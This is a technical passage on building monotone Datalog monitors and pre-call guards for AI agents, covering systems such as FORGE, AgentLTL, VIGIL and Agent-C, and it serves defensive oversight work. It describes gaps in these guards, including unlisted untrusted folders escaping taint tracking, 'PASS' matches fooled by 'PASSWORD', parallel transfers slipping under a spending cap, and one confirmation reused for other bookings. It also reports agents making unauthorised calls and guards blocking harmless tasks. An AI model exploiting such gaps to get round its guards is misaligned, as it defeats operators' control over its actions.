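This rule is monotone in the facts, so its violations survive even if events arrive out of order.

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) introduced the general idea, now often called explicit negation, in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*. Unlike negation as failure, an explicit negation holds only if the program derives it. In their example, a school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is coming. Negation as failure lets the bus cross whenever there is no information about a train, while explicit negation lets it cross only if the program derives that no train is coming. In Datalog, a separate relation such as `approval_denied` can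 represent the explicit negation.

This changes the rule's meaning a lot, because an unanswered request no longer counts as a violation. The refund run contains no refusals, so the new rule never reports anything, and it would also report nothing if nobody reviewed any refunds. The new rule suits processes in which somebody has to answer each request. An approval service can help by recording a refusal when a request has gone unanswered for a day. The time limit is then set in the service, and the monitor only reads the recorded refusals.

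The rule also works only if refusals cannot be reversed. If a supervisor can refuse a refund and later approve it, the author should count a refusal only if it came before the payment and no approval came between the two. This condition brings back a "not", but one that applies only to events before the payment.

Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar technique for deleting items from shopping carts. The servers add deleted items to a second set instead of removing them from the set of added items. Both sets only grow, but the cart's contents, which are the items added and not deleted, can still shrink. Likewise, when refusals are recorded, the list of refused refunds can only grow, but the list of undecided refunds remains provisional.

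### Report pending duties separately

A deadline rule reports nothing between the refund and the deadline, but an operator may still want to see which receipts are missing. A second relation can show them:

```
pending(O) :- refund(T, O), not expired(T), not in_time(O, T).
violation_c2(O) :- refund(T, O), expired(T), not in_time(O, T).
```

On the refund run, the two relations develop as follows:

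| After event | Pending, two events allowed | Violated, two events allowed | Pending, three events allowed | Violated, three events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 approval(a) | none | none | none | none |
| 2 refund(a) | a | none | a | none |
| 3 refund(b) | a, b | none | a, b | none |
| 4 receipt(a) | b | none | b | none |
| 5 approval(b) | none | b | b | none |
| 6 receipt(b) | none | b | none | none |
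| 7 run_end | none | b | none | none |

The meaning of `violation_c2` is unchanged. `pending` is not monotone and shouldn't be, since it lists open duties and has to drop each one once it is fulfilled. An operator can also use it to keep the agent from stopping while a duty is open. The author only has to keep it out of rules whose results must never be withdrawn. A rule that derives a violation whenever `pending` contains an order would bring back all of rule C's false alarms.

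### Stamp each verdict with its position

The last rewrite keeps the provisional verdict but records when it applied:

```
receipted_by(O, T, N) :- event(N), refund(T, O), receipt(S, O), S > T, S <= N.
open_as_of(O, N) :- event(N), refund(T, O), T <= N, not receipted_by(O, T, N).
```

By the end of the refund run, these rules have derived five facts. Order a was open as of events 2 and 3, and order b was open as of events 3, 4 and 5. The receipt for b at event 6 removes none of these facts, because it doesn't change whether b was open as of an earlier event. Two auditors who copy the log at different times will now agree on every position that both copies contain.

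Law and colleagues do the same with aggregates. A continuous count, which returns the running total after each new item, is monotone because later items only add results.

A stamped fact describes one moment in the run, so it should not be read as a breach. These facts also take up space. If 100 refunds stay open through a run of 10,000 events, the engine stores about a million of them. Storing only the positions where each duty opened and closed preserves the same information.

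### Which rewrite fits which requirement

| Requirement | Example | Rewrite | When a violation is reported | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before an action | approval before a refund | past-anchored negation | at the action | later approvals don't count |
| Duty with a time limit | receipt within an hour | deadline | once the time limit has passed | late receipts don't count |
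| Duty with no time limit | receipt by the end of the run | completeness marker | at the marker | none on finished runs |
| Veto | no refund after a refusal | recorded refusal | once both events are in the log | silence is allowed |
| List of unfinished work | missing receipts | separate `pending` relation | never, for pending items | missing receipts are no longer violations |
| History of the run | refunds open at a given event | stamped verdict | never | describes a moment, not the run |

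A policy may need several of these techniques. For example, "Refunds need approval beforehand and a receipt within an hour" needs negation limited to events before the refund to check for approval, a deadline for the receipt, and probably a `pending` list for refunds still awaiting a receipt during that hour.

### The general condition

In every rewrite that still uses "not", except `pending`, the non-negated part of the rule includes an event after which the negated relation can no longer change. For past-anchored negation, this event is the refund. For the others, it is the marker, the event in the stamp, or the event that passes the deadline. Including such an event is enough to make a rule monotone in the trace.

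In a stratified program, the violation relation depends positively on every relation it uses, directly or through other rules, without passing through a "not". The violation relation is monotone in the trace if every rule for it and for those relations meets this condition: whenever the rule's non-negated conditions match on a prefix, no extension of that prefix changes whether its negated facts hold.

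Let u be a prefix and uv an extension of it. If the collected rules derive a fact from u, they also derive it from uv. The proof is by induction on the strata, the layers in which the engine computes the relations.

1. **Input relations.** The log only grows, so uv contains every input fact of u.
2. **A higher layer.** Assume the claim for all lower layers, and go through the facts of this layer in the order in which the engine derives them from u. Take one such fact, h, and the rule that derives it.
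   - The rule's non-negated conditions are input facts, facts from lower layers, or facts of the same layer that the engine derived before h. All of them still hold on uv.
   - The rule's negated facts do not hold on u. Its non-negated conditions match on u, so by the property above the negated facts do not hold on uv either.
   - Comparisons such as `S < T` do not depend on the log.

   The same rule therefore derives h from uv.

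The violations belong to one of these layers, so every violation derived from u is also derived from uv.

An author can usually check the condition by looking for an upper bound on every position that a negated relation reads. `valid_approval` passes because the approval and the revocation must both come before T, the position of a refund that the violation rule has already matched. Rule C fails because the receipt has a lower bound but no upper bound.

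This check complements the test that counts negations. Rule B passes the check for upper bounds, although the counting test gives a false warning for it. Rule D, which looks for an agent that has read every part of a password, passes the counting test but fails the check for upper bounds. Its relation `some_unseen` has no upper bound because the agent may read another part at any time. Rule D is still safe, because the proof needs only the half of the condition that requires an absent fact to stay absent, and `some_unseen` can't become true again once it is false.

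Some rules fail both checks even though their results can only grow. Law and colleagues give the example of merging time intervals that overlap or touch. One version finds gaps between intervals and uses "not" to keep the stretches without a gap. Another, recursive version joins two intervals whenever the second starts no later than the first ends, and repeats this until nothing new appears. It gives the same answer without negation. The recursive version is the better choice for checking whether a file was public for a whole day without interruption, because it can pass a simple automatic check.

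A language can also enforce the condition. In the version of Datalog that Mantenoglou uses, each rule has a single time variable and can derive facts only for the present step, from facts about that step or earlier ones. The facts the engine has computed up to step t are therefore complete, and later data cannot change them. The language can still express deadlines, but it cannot express rule C without one.

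### What the log has to guarantee

The proof relies on four assumptions about the log and the software around it.

The log must be append-only. Monitors sometimes delete old events to save memory, which can undo a final verdict. Deleting the refund of order b would also remove its violation, and deleting an old approval could cause a false violation when the refund comes. A safer design carries the conclusion forward. In an example from Ronca and colleagues, a network monitor blacklists suspicious machines, and one rule copies each blacklist entry to the next time step, so the system can delete the record of the attack that caused it. A monitor could carry approvals forward in the same way and then discard the original messages.

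The order of events must be settled, because even rule B's violations are provisional if an earlier approval can arrive late.

Rules must not read state that the system overwrites. Power and Koutris illustrate the problem with a counter that can go up and down. Every value remains reachable from every other, so no question about the counter gets a final answer unless the answer is the same for all values. An order's current status or an account's current balance may behave the same way. The remedy is to log every change as a separate event and have the rule read the value at the position of the refund.

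Finally, an external check must give the same result at every evaluation. Palumbo and colleagues let Datalog policies call outside functions, including classifiers. If the engine calls a classifier again at each evaluation, an email may count as an approval after event 3 but not after event 4, even though nothing relevant has happened. The monitor should call the classifier once and log the answer for the rules to use. It should do the same with staff directory lookups, because the person who approved a refund as a manager may have a different job next week.

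### Closing the world step by step

Database researchers had already worked out this way of using "not" for data streams. *Logical Foundations of Continuous Query Languages for Data Streams* (Zaniolo, 2012) replaces the usual closed-world assumption with a progressive one. When a fact with timestamp T arrives, the system may treat earlier facts as false if they don't follow from the data received so far, but it cannot yet do so for facts with later timestamps.

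Once event 3 arrives in the refund run, nothing can be added at positions 1 and 2, so the closed-world assumption is safe for those positions. The monitor can therefore conclude that no approval of order b came before the refund, which is all that rule B requires. Rules A and C also depend on later positions, which are still open.

This restriction fits Law and colleagues' result that only monotone stream queries can deliver their answers before the input ends. In their proof, the system recomputes the answer after each new item and outputs only what is new. A monitor with monotone rules can do the same, so the software that receives its alerts never has to process a correction.

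### Why storing the first alarm is not enough

A monitor can permanently keep every violation it derives, without any change to the rule. Engineers call this *latching*. The output can then only grow, but any false alarm in it becomes permanent. With rule C, both refunds would stay on the list even though both receipts arrived.

Latching turns rule A into rule B if the monitor evaluates the rule after every event, because the monitor then stores a violation exactly when a refund has no approval at the moment of payment. This changes the policy from "sign-off at some point" to "permission beforehand" without anyone deciding to change it.

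The result also depends on how often the monitor runs. If it evaluates rule A after every event, it stores a violation at event 3. If it evaluates the rule only after events 2, 5 and 7, it finds the approval of b already in the log and stores nothing. Rule B reports b on either schedule, but two events later on the less frequent one.

Latching a verdict, or storing it permanently, is safe if the verdict is already final. Power and Koutris model machines that can each set a permanent "ready" flag to announce that the answer will not change. They prove that a machine is guaranteed to set this flag correctly only if no further data could change the answer. A monitor should apply the same standard before it latches a violation.

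### Replaying every prefix

Authors can test a rewritten rule on recorded runs. The test evaluates the old and the new rule after every event of each run, as a live monitor would have done, and takes three measurements:

- **Withdrawn violations.** How many violations appear after one event and are missing after the next?
- **Changed results.** Do the two rules derive different violations from the complete run?
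- **Added delay.** If both rules report the same violation at the end, how many events later did the new rule first report it?

The refund run gives these results for the first two:

| Rule | First report | Withdrawn | Violations on the complete run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: approval at any time | b at event 3 | 1 | none |
| A with a past anchor (rule B) | b at event 3 | 0 | b |
| A with recorded refusals | none | 0 | none |
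| C: receipt at any later time | a at event 2, b at event 3 | 2 | none |
| C with two events allowed | b at event 5 | 0 | b |
| C with three events allowed | none | 0 | none |
| C with `run_end` | none | 0 | none |

All the rewrites eliminate withdrawals. Two of them, the past anchor and the two-event deadline, also add a violation that the original rule doesn't find on the complete run. This changes the policy, so the policy's owner should approve it.

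This run can't show the added delay, because no original violation lasts to the end. Suppose event 6 is a file read and the receipt for b never arrives. Rule C reports b at event 3 and keeps reporting it. The versions that allow two and three events report it at events 5 and 6, and the version with `run_end` at event 7, so the added delays are two, three and four events. A test set therefore needs some runs with real violations to measure the delay.

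A delay of two events would hardly matter for a missing receipt, but it could make a warning about an attack come too late. Kekatos and colleagues measured how early their approval rules fired in 1,931 successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. In 52.4% of the attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful tool call, with a median lead of one call. If a rewrite delayed these warnings by two calls, at least half of them would arrive after the last harmful call.

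A rule that is not monotone can still have zero withdrawals on recorded runs. Rule A passes the test on any set of runs without late approvals, and public benchmarks contain few approvals of any kind. AgentDojo has none because the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In STAC, Kekatos and colleagues found an explicit approval step in only 6 of the 483 attack chains. AgentDojo and STAC also lack timestamps, so they can test deadlines counted in events but not in hours. τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks, is more useful. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives permission before the agent changes any data, although the test's author would have to extract these approvals from the chat messages.

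An operator's own logs are probably a better source, and the author can use them to test the rule more strictly by adding invented events. Whenever the rule derives a violation, the test appends one possible next event, such as an approval or a receipt for a known order, checks whether the violation remains, then removes that event and tries another. After event 3 of the refund run, an invented approval of b cancels rule A's violation, so this test exposes the problem even if the recorded log stops there.

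## When may a guard act on a missing event before a tool call runs?

A *guard* checks each proposed tool call before it runs and can block it. A monitor that only reports can list a verdict as open and wait for more events, but a guard must allow or block the call at once, because the agent is waiting for the result and the guard cannot undo a call that has run. It therefore blocks a call when a required approval is missing, even though the approval may still arrive. This is sound if the guard checks only whether the agent may make this call now, given what came before it.

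### Why the answer is final

When the agent proposes to refund order b, the guard evaluates its rules on the log up to that moment. Later events extend the log but don't change the part the guard used, so the answer is final however many layers of negation the rules contain. Past-anchored negation also gives final answers, but it does so by comparing log positions within the rule instead of relying on when the guard runs it.

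A guard can treat "never approved" and "not yet approved" the same way, because the agent currently lacks permission in both cases. Palumbo and colleagues give an example from OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants. A client asks for results from an unreleased product, and a rule blocks the reply unless a vice-president has approved it. If the vice-president refuses or doesn't answer, nothing goes to the client.

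With a guard that requires earlier approval, the refund run changes from event 3 onward:

| Event | Guard's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 approval(a) | |
| 2 refund(a) proposed | allowed |
| 3 refund(b) proposed | denied |
| 4 receipt(a) | |
| 5 approval(b) | |
| 6 refund(b) proposed again | allowed |
| 7 receipt(b) | |

The answers at events 3 and 6 are compatible because they concern two different calls. The agent had no permission to refund b at event 3, and the approval at event 5 doesn't change that. It did have permission at event 6. The denial stopped the agent from paying before anyone approved, so an auditor would be wrong to count it as a false alarm because the refund eventually went through.

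Some policies can't take this form. When a refund is paid, a guard can't yet tell whether "Every refund gets a later receipt" will be met, so it can only enforce a related condition on the next call, such as a ban on new refunds while a receipt is missing.

### How FORGE reaches a decision

FORGE, the guard that Palumbo and colleagues built and first circulated as PCAS, wraps the agent's tool functions and web requests. Each proposed action first goes to a monitor, which evaluates a Datalog policy with stratified negation. The action runs only if the monitor allows it. *Securing AI agents*, a post from SASY Labs, the group that hosts FORGE's code, explains that the design treats the language model as untrusted. The guarantee is meant to hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent's behaviour.

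Policy authors write rules for two predicates, Allow and Deny. In the first version, one further rule combined them, which in simplified form is:

```
authorized(A) :- action(A), allow(A), not deny(A).
```

A single matching Deny rule blocks a call, even if Allow rules also match it. If neither kind of rule matches, the rule above blocks the call by default. If the default is instead to allow, a policy can consist of Deny rules alone, as FORGE's airline and retail policies do.

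*Temporal policies* describes a similar guard that AWS offers. The guard checks conditions on past events at every request, blocks requests by default, and lets a "forbid" rule override any "permit" rule.

FORGE stores a run as a graph of messages, intended tool calls and tool results, with an arrow from each event to the events it influenced. It evaluates a policy on the *backward slice* of a proposed action rather than on the whole log. The slice contains every event from which a path of arrows leads to the action. In a FORGE policy, "not approved" therefore means that the slice contains no approval. If several agents work together, an approval that one of them received doesn't count for another unless some message passed it on.

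A call's slice stays the same as the run continues, because FORGE adds each new event with arrows from earlier events only, so a later event can never acquire a path to an old call. Palumbo and colleagues build this into their definition of compliance, under which a run complies if the policy allowed every executed action on its slice of the graph just before that action. The definition assumes that the graph was complete at that moment. FORGE checks this with sequence numbers but cannot always ensure it when tasks run concurrently.

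### The push rule, event by event

One of the FORGE deployments guards a coding agent in VS Code Copilot Chat. Developers can review and undo the agent's local edits, but `git push` sends them to a shared repository, where other people and automated builds may use them at once. The policy therefore blocks a push until a security scanner has passed every edit. Simplified from the published listing, the rules are:

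```
covered(E) :- edit(E), pass(S), depends_on(S, E).
uncovered(E) :- edit(E), not covered(E).
deny(A) :- push(A), uncovered(E).
```

`pass(S)` holds if `S` is a passing scan result, and `depends_on(S, E)` holds if edit `E` is among the events that led to `S`. A scan that the agent ran before an edit doesn't cover that edit.

Suppose the agent edits a file, passes a scan, edits again and tries to push:

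| Event | Uncovered edits | Guard's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 first edit | 1 | |
| 2 passing scan | none | |
| 3 second edit | 3 | |
| 4 push proposed | 3 | denied |
| 5 passing scan | none | |
| 6 push proposed | none | allowed |

The relation `uncovered` gains a fact at event 1, loses it at event 2, gains another at event 3 and loses that one at event 5. It would be useless as a violation rule because it would report every edit and then withdraw the report. The guard reads `uncovered` only at events 4 and 6, and neither result needs correcting later.

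An auditor could still get a different result by loading all six events into a Datalog engine and querying which pushes the rule denies. The scan at event 5 covers both edits, so `uncovered` is empty and the engine denies neither push. The denial at event 4 disappears, although no scan had covered the second edit when the agent tried to publish it.

The same evaluation can also produce a denial that never happened. If the agent edits another file at event 7 and hasn't scanned it yet, the engine denies both pushes, including the one the guard correctly allowed at event 6.

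To check old decisions, the auditor can evaluate each push on its own slice, or put the position of the push into the rule. For a single agent, and with events named by their positions, the second option looks like this:

```
covered_by(E, T) :- push(T), edit(E), pass(S), E < S, S < T.
deny_at(T) :- push(T), edit(E), E < T, not covered_by(E, T).
```

On any extension of the six-event log, these rules deny the push at event 4 and not the one at event 6.

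The auditor also needs a record of the denied calls. When FORGE denies an action, it leaves the action out of the graph but keeps the agent's intention to call the tool. AWS's guard logs a denied call as an error rather than a response, so if a policy requires a response from an approval tool, a blocked call to that tool can't count as an approval.

Palumbo and colleagues also describe a demonstration in which a denial leads the agent to fix a security flaw. The agent adds a search function that inserts the user's text directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The unit tests pass because none of them covers such an attack. The guard denies the push, the agent runs the scanner, and the scanner finds the flaw. After the agent repairs the code and the required scans pass, its next push succeeds.

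Another rule blocks new edits once the uncovered ones total more than 1,000 changed lines. It doesn't affect what the agent can publish, but it makes the agent scan earlier, when a flaw is easier to trace to the edit that caused it.

### Which way does a missing fact err?

A guard's answer is final for the record it used, but the record may be wrong. It may lack a fact that is true or contain one that is false. The place of the "not" then determines whether the guard blocks a legitimate call or lets a harmful one through. Compare these two rules:

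```
deny(A) :- refund(A, O), not approved(O).   % deny unless approved
allow(A) :- email(A), not tainted(A).       % allow unless tainted
```

A call is *tainted* if it depends on content from an untrusted source, such as a web page that an attacker may have written. The possible errors are:

| Rule | Fact is missing from the record | Fact is wrongly in the record |
|---|---|---|
| "not" in Deny: deny unless approved | blocks an approved refund | permits a refund that nobody approved |
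| "not" in Allow: allow unless tainted | permits an email influenced by untrusted content | blocks a harmless email |

The number of negations between an event and the decision explains the table, as it did for monotone rules. The rule for `authorized` contains `not deny(A)`, so there are two negations between an approval and the decision, and a missing approval can only change "allowed" to "denied". There is one negation between taint and the decision, so missing taint can only change "denied" to "allowed".

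Rule authors have to count every "not" between a fact and the final decision. The rule `deny(A) :- tainted(A)` contains no "not", but the rule for `authorized` contains one, so a missing taint fact can also make the guard permit a call it should deny.

#### When the guard blocks too much

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much a guard can block when permissions are missing. Their guard evaluates rules about the past before each call. They tested it on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in sessions with permission to read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The completion rate stayed the same in the telecom tasks, where harmless work requires no changes to data.

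A fact can also be missing because a classifier failed to detect it. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times and tested each translation in 15 trials. Eight of the 75 trials failed, seven of them on the same cancellation task. Some translations denied any cancellation without a recognised reason, and the classifier didn't recognise this customer's wording of the reason. The hand-written policy used a similar classifier but passed every trial, because a reason was only one of several ways to qualify for a cancellation.

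#### When the guard permits too much

Under "deny unless approved", a false approval is the dangerous error. The published push rule accepts a scan if the scanner's message contains the text "PASS". A failed scan whose message mentions a hard-coded "PASSWORD" could therefore count as a pass, depending on the scanner's wording. Matching a separate status field would avoid this.

For taint, the dangerous error is a missing fact. One FORGE policy blocks emails to outsiders if the agent has read both sensitive data and an untrusted file, and it identifies untrusted files by their paths. If an attacker's file is in a folder that the policy doesn't list, reading it adds no taint fact, so the policy doesn't block the email.

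A fact can also be missing because it arrives after the guard's check. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example from Dogwood, the policy language that AWS uses for these rules. A policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero at each check, so the guard allows all three. If it adds up requests, the third request brings the total to $6,000, and the guard denies it.

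This suggests logging facts that count against a call, such as money already committed, when the agent makes the request, and logging facts that count in its favour, such as an approval, only once they are complete. Sankar and colleagues do the first by recording each allowed call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time operation while its result is still unknown.

#### Giving "unknown" its own answer

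Both kinds of rule become safer if the guard distinguishes "false" from "could not find out". In *LEANGUARD*'s design, a condition that reads a missing or malformed field produces an error instead of "false", and the guard allows a call only if no relevant condition produced an error. Negating a condition therefore can't turn missing data into permission. SASY's *Confidence Report (experimental)* makes the same distinction in a table of airline decisions, where a request from a customer of unknown membership level gets GUARD_DENY, while some requests from regular members get an ordinary DENY.

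A Datalog author can achieve this by requiring a record that the check took place:

```
allow(A) :- email(A), taint_checked(A), not tainted(A).
```

If the taint tracker crashes, `taint_checked(A)` is missing and the guard blocks the email. This new fact is a completeness marker for a single call. It is only as reliable as the tracker, which may finish its check and still overlook something.

Palumbo and colleagues closed a similar gap in one of their policies. The policy denied a tainted call if its destination did not come from the user or another trusted source. If the destination field was empty, the rule had nothing to test, so the guard allowed the call. They added a rule that denies tainted calls with an empty destination.

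Blocking seems right when a fact is unknown and the call would move money or delete data, but it is less clearly right when the call is itself a remedy, such as freezing a stolen card. In that case, a guard can pass the decision to a person. SASY's *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* describes a coding agent's Datalog guard, which returns "allow", "ask" or "deny".

### One confirmation, many bookings

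A decision can be final, rest on a complete record and still be wrong because the rule is too broad. FORGE's airline policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent books a flight:

```
deny(A) :- book_reservation(A), not user_confirmed.
```

Palumbo and colleagues state that the confirmation can be anywhere in the user messages that led to the call, and that the rule does not tie it to a particular reservation. A customer who says "yes" to a flight to Oslo therefore satisfies the rule for every later booking, so the guard would allow the agent to book a flight to Rome that the customer only asked about.

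The error is that the rule checks whether the user has confirmed something, which is weaker than checking whether the user has confirmed this booking. No late or missing event causes it. Because `user_confirmed` stays true once it is true, the rule would pass any test for withdrawn verdicts, so the rule's author has to notice the error.

The retail policy is stricter. An earlier confirmation counts for a later call only if the agent's proposal matched the call's arguments and concerned the same order. AWS's guard can make similar comparisons. In one example, the agent may sell shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. In another, the agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier balance lookup returned.

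Matching the details doesn't limit how often the agent can use an approval. As the share example is written, one approval to sell 100 shares covers every sale of 100 shares of that stock for an hour. Sankar and colleagues go further by tying each confirmation to the exact proposal and the current state of the data, and by letting the agent use it only once. In Datalog, single use could look like this, where X stands for the details of the booking:

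```
spent(C, T) :- request(T, X), confirmed(C, X), booked(B, X), C < B, B < T.
fresh(T) :- request(T, X), confirmed(C, X), C < T, not spent(C, T).
deny(T) :- request(T, X), not fresh(T).
```

If the user confirms at event 1 and the agent books at event 2, the guard denies a second request for the same booking at event 3 because the first booking already used the confirmation. Both uses of "not" are past-anchored, so the decision is still final. The rules also depend on the log recording each booking before the next request arrives.

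A request can also be reusable when it identifies a file indirectly, for example when a user asks the agent to delete the largest one. Another FORGE policy allowed such a deletion if at least one listing in the log showed the file as the largest. Once the agent had deleted that file and listed the folder again, the next-largest file became the largest, and the same request would have covered it too. Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that denies the deletion if any listing in the log points to a different file.

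Such errors also occur in products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors had fixed in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. The sample is small and includes only reported flaws, but it suggests that rule authors should check what an approval covers at least as carefully as when it arrived.

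The user may also change part of a request after approving it. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes canceling only the permissions the change affects and asking only for what is then missing. If a customer moves a flight by a day, the agent would need a new confirmation of the date but could keep the permission to use the same credit card.

### What denials and retries cost

Palumbo and colleagues evaluated FORGE by comparing agents with and without the guard. Their tests measure how agents cope with denials, but none isolates the effect of negation, because the guard adds a whole policy at once and some of its rules contain no "not".

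The clearest case is a drug-safety study. A team of five agents answers questions such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. One of the agents queries a database of the US Food and Drug Administration and must first obtain approval through a registration tool. Palumbo and colleagues ran three questions five times each, which gives 15 trials with the guard and 15 without:

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
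|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised queries | 40 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Mean time per trial | 59.4 s | 67.3 s |
| Mean cost per trial | $0.059 | $0.071 |

With the guard, the agents also attempted 40 queries without approval. After each denial, the agent called the registration tool until it obtained approval, then retried the query. There were so many denials because an approval counts only within one working session, and every hand-over to the database agent starts a new session. If the denials caused all of the extra time, each added about three seconds.

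The delay was short because the approval came from a tool that the agent could call again immediately, but a human supervisor might take an hour to answer. A guard can also act on an absence without using "not" in its rule. The rule for these queries, as first published, allows a query if the agent has an approval, and the default blocks all others.

The customer-service study is much larger, with 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, three language models, and four trials per task and model, or 1,968 trials per arm. The guard denied 246 calls, 85 of them because the agent had skipped a check or lacked the user's consent. The agent still completed 160 of the 199 trials with at least one denial. Across all tasks, success rose from about 75% to 81% for airline and from 86% to 87% for retail, as calculated from the published figures. In an earlier test, success rose much more, from 48%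 to 93%, but that test used only six tasks, chosen to provoke violations.

Agents recovered less often in the security benchmark AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a prompt that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE's policy on the origin of data reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. The agent completed the task in only 36 of the 151 harmless runs in which the guard refused a call.

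The difference probably depends on what the agent can do after a denial. A customer-service agent can look up the order or ask the customer to confirm, which supplies the missing fact before the next call. In AgentDojo, the user can't answer, and the agent can't undo having read an untrusted page. Retrying helps when the guard blocked the call because an event was missing, but if the guard blocked it because of an event already in the log, the agent has to propose a different call.

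The wording of a denial also affects whether agents recover from it. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange. With the hint, agents recovered 48 actions after a denial, up from 34. Four of the five models completed more tasks, but the largest completed fewer, 71.2% instead of 75.9%. FORGE rules can carry similar messages. For a rule that acts on an absence, the message can identify the missing event that the agent needs before it tries again.

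## What happens to duties still open when the agent stops?

"Close every file you open" is an *obligation*, a duty that one event triggers and a later event discharges. A guard can block a refund that lacks an approval, but when an agent never closes a file, there is no call for the guard to block. While the agent is running, it can still close the file, so a monitor has no final violation to report. If the agent stops with the file open, the violation is final, but the agent can no longer close the file.

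Three systems for tool-using agents handle open duties differently. VIGIL reports a breach at the end of the run, AgentLTL lowers a score for it, and Agent-C checks for open duties when the model tries to stop.

### VIGIL judges open duties at the end

Li and colleagues write policies as statements about *patterns*, where a pattern describes a kind of event, such as a successful refund. Most statements take one of six forms. The last column follows from their definitions:

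| Form | Example | When a violation becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | the agent never deletes customer records | at the deletion |
| Precedence | approval before a refund | at the refund |
| Until | after opening the ledger, no hand-over until the agent closes it | at the hand-over |
| Bounded response | a receipt within two events of a refund | after two events without a receipt, or at the end of the run |
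| Response | a receipt at some point after a refund | at the end of the run |
| Resolved by the end | the last saved spreadsheet has no formula errors | at the end of the run |

Compliance usually becomes final only when the run ends, because another refund or file may follow. One exception is a precedence rule such as "read the refund policy before paying any refund". If the agent reads the policy before its first refund, no later event can break the rule.

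VIGIL has to wait until the run ends to check open obligations because of how it encodes a response. For each refund, it builds a formula that joins with "or" the later events that could be the receipt. Right after the refund there are no such events, and an empty "or" is false, so a check at that moment would report every refund, as rule C does. A bounded response can be checked before the run ends, so a monitor that holds it back with the other obligations reports some violations later than it could.

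Unlike "response", "resolved by the end" judges only the last triggering event. Suppose the agent saves a spreadsheet with errors at event 3 and a corrected version at event 5. The second save replaces the first and contains no errors, so the agent complies. Under the "response" rule "every save needs a later error-free save", the save at event 5 would need another one after it, and the agent could never comply. Under "resolved by the end", a faulty save at event 7 would reopen the duty and turn the verdict bad again.

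When a duty is still open at the end of a run, VIGIL's report identifies the event that triggered it. Here, it tells an operator that the ledger opened at event 1 was never closed. The report comes too late to block anything, so a person or another program has to close the file.

VIGIL translates a written policy using the actions and values that appear in the run, so if the agent never closes any file, `close` is missing from that vocabulary. The formal definition treats a condition on an unseen action as false, which correctly makes the unclosed file a violation. The implementation instead reports clauses it cannot match to the run as unsupported. An operator should treat an unsupported obligation as a possible breach, since the clause may be unsupported because the agent never took the action that would discharge it.

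### AgentLTL leaves them to the final score

*AgentLTL* checks each proposed call live, but only against constraints that have a bad prefix. "Every search is eventually followed by a citation" has none, because the agent can always add a citation later. It affects only the compliance score, which AgentLTL calculates from the finished trace:

score = 1 − (weight of violated constraints ÷ weight of all constraints)

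If a procedure has constraints with weights 4, 3 and 1, and the agent misses only the one with weight 3, the score is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. This scoring suits benchmarks and training, where partial credit is useful, but it gives no protection during the run. An operator who sees only the total also cannot tell a missing citation from a database left open.

Some constraints can be only partly enforced while the agent is running. "Call the validator exactly three times" has a bad prefix, because a fourth call violates it permanently. A guard can block that call, but it cannot determine that two calls are too few until the agent stops. Classifying the whole constraint as "live" or "deferred" hides this difference, so an author may prefer to write "at most three" and "at least three" as separate constraints.

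### Agent-C checks when the model tries to stop

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a guard that checks tool calls as the model generates them. Its policy language includes "before" and "after" rules. The file policy is an "after" rule that requires the agent to call `close` on a file after calling `open` on it.

Agent-C translates the policy and the trace into logic and passes both to a solver, a program that looks for a way to make all the given statements true at once. The recorded events fix the start of the run, and the solver can fill in the rest. The only general restriction is that the run must eventually end. A proposed call is compliant if the solver finds a continuation that satisfies the whole policy.

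For an agent that opens the ledger and then tries to stop, the check works like this:

1. The agent proposes to open the ledger. The solver can place a `close` at position 2 and the end at position 3, so Agent-C allows the call.
2. The model writes a reply without a tool call, which Agent-C treats as an attempt to stop. It places an end event at position 2 and runs the solver again.
3. No position remains for the `close`, so the solver finds no solution. The run ends with an error status, and Agent-C discards the model's reply.

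The error status distinguishes this run from a clean one, but the ledger remains open. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with the safe ending complies with the policy, but their proof doesn't cover runs that end in error.

The solver must find one continuation that satisfies all the rules, so Agent-C also catches conflicts that checking each rule separately would miss. In the earlier ticket example, Agent-C would block the paying customer's cancellation itself, because no continuation after it could satisfy both booking rules.

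The solver may find a continuation that the agent cannot carry out. For example, it can add a `close` that appears to succeed even if the file server is down. "After" rules also cannot refer to the later call's output, so a `close` that returns an error still discharges the duty. VIGIL's patterns can require a successful status, which is safer for this kind of policy.

### Making the stop an action that a guard can deny

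These designs suggest giving the agent an explicit `finish` action and having a guard deny it while any duty is open. Instead of "the agent eventually closes every file", the guard enforces "the agent doesn't finish while a file is open". This second policy is a safety property, and the guard can check it when the agent calls `finish`.

In Datalog, with `finish(F)` for an attempt to stop at position F, the rule is:

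```
closed_by(X, T, F) :- finish(F), open(T, X), close(S, X), T < S, S < F.
deny(F) :- finish(F), open(T, X), T < F, not closed_by(X, T, F).
```

The negated condition covers only events before F, so each decision is final:

| Event | Open files | Guard's answer |
|---|---|---|
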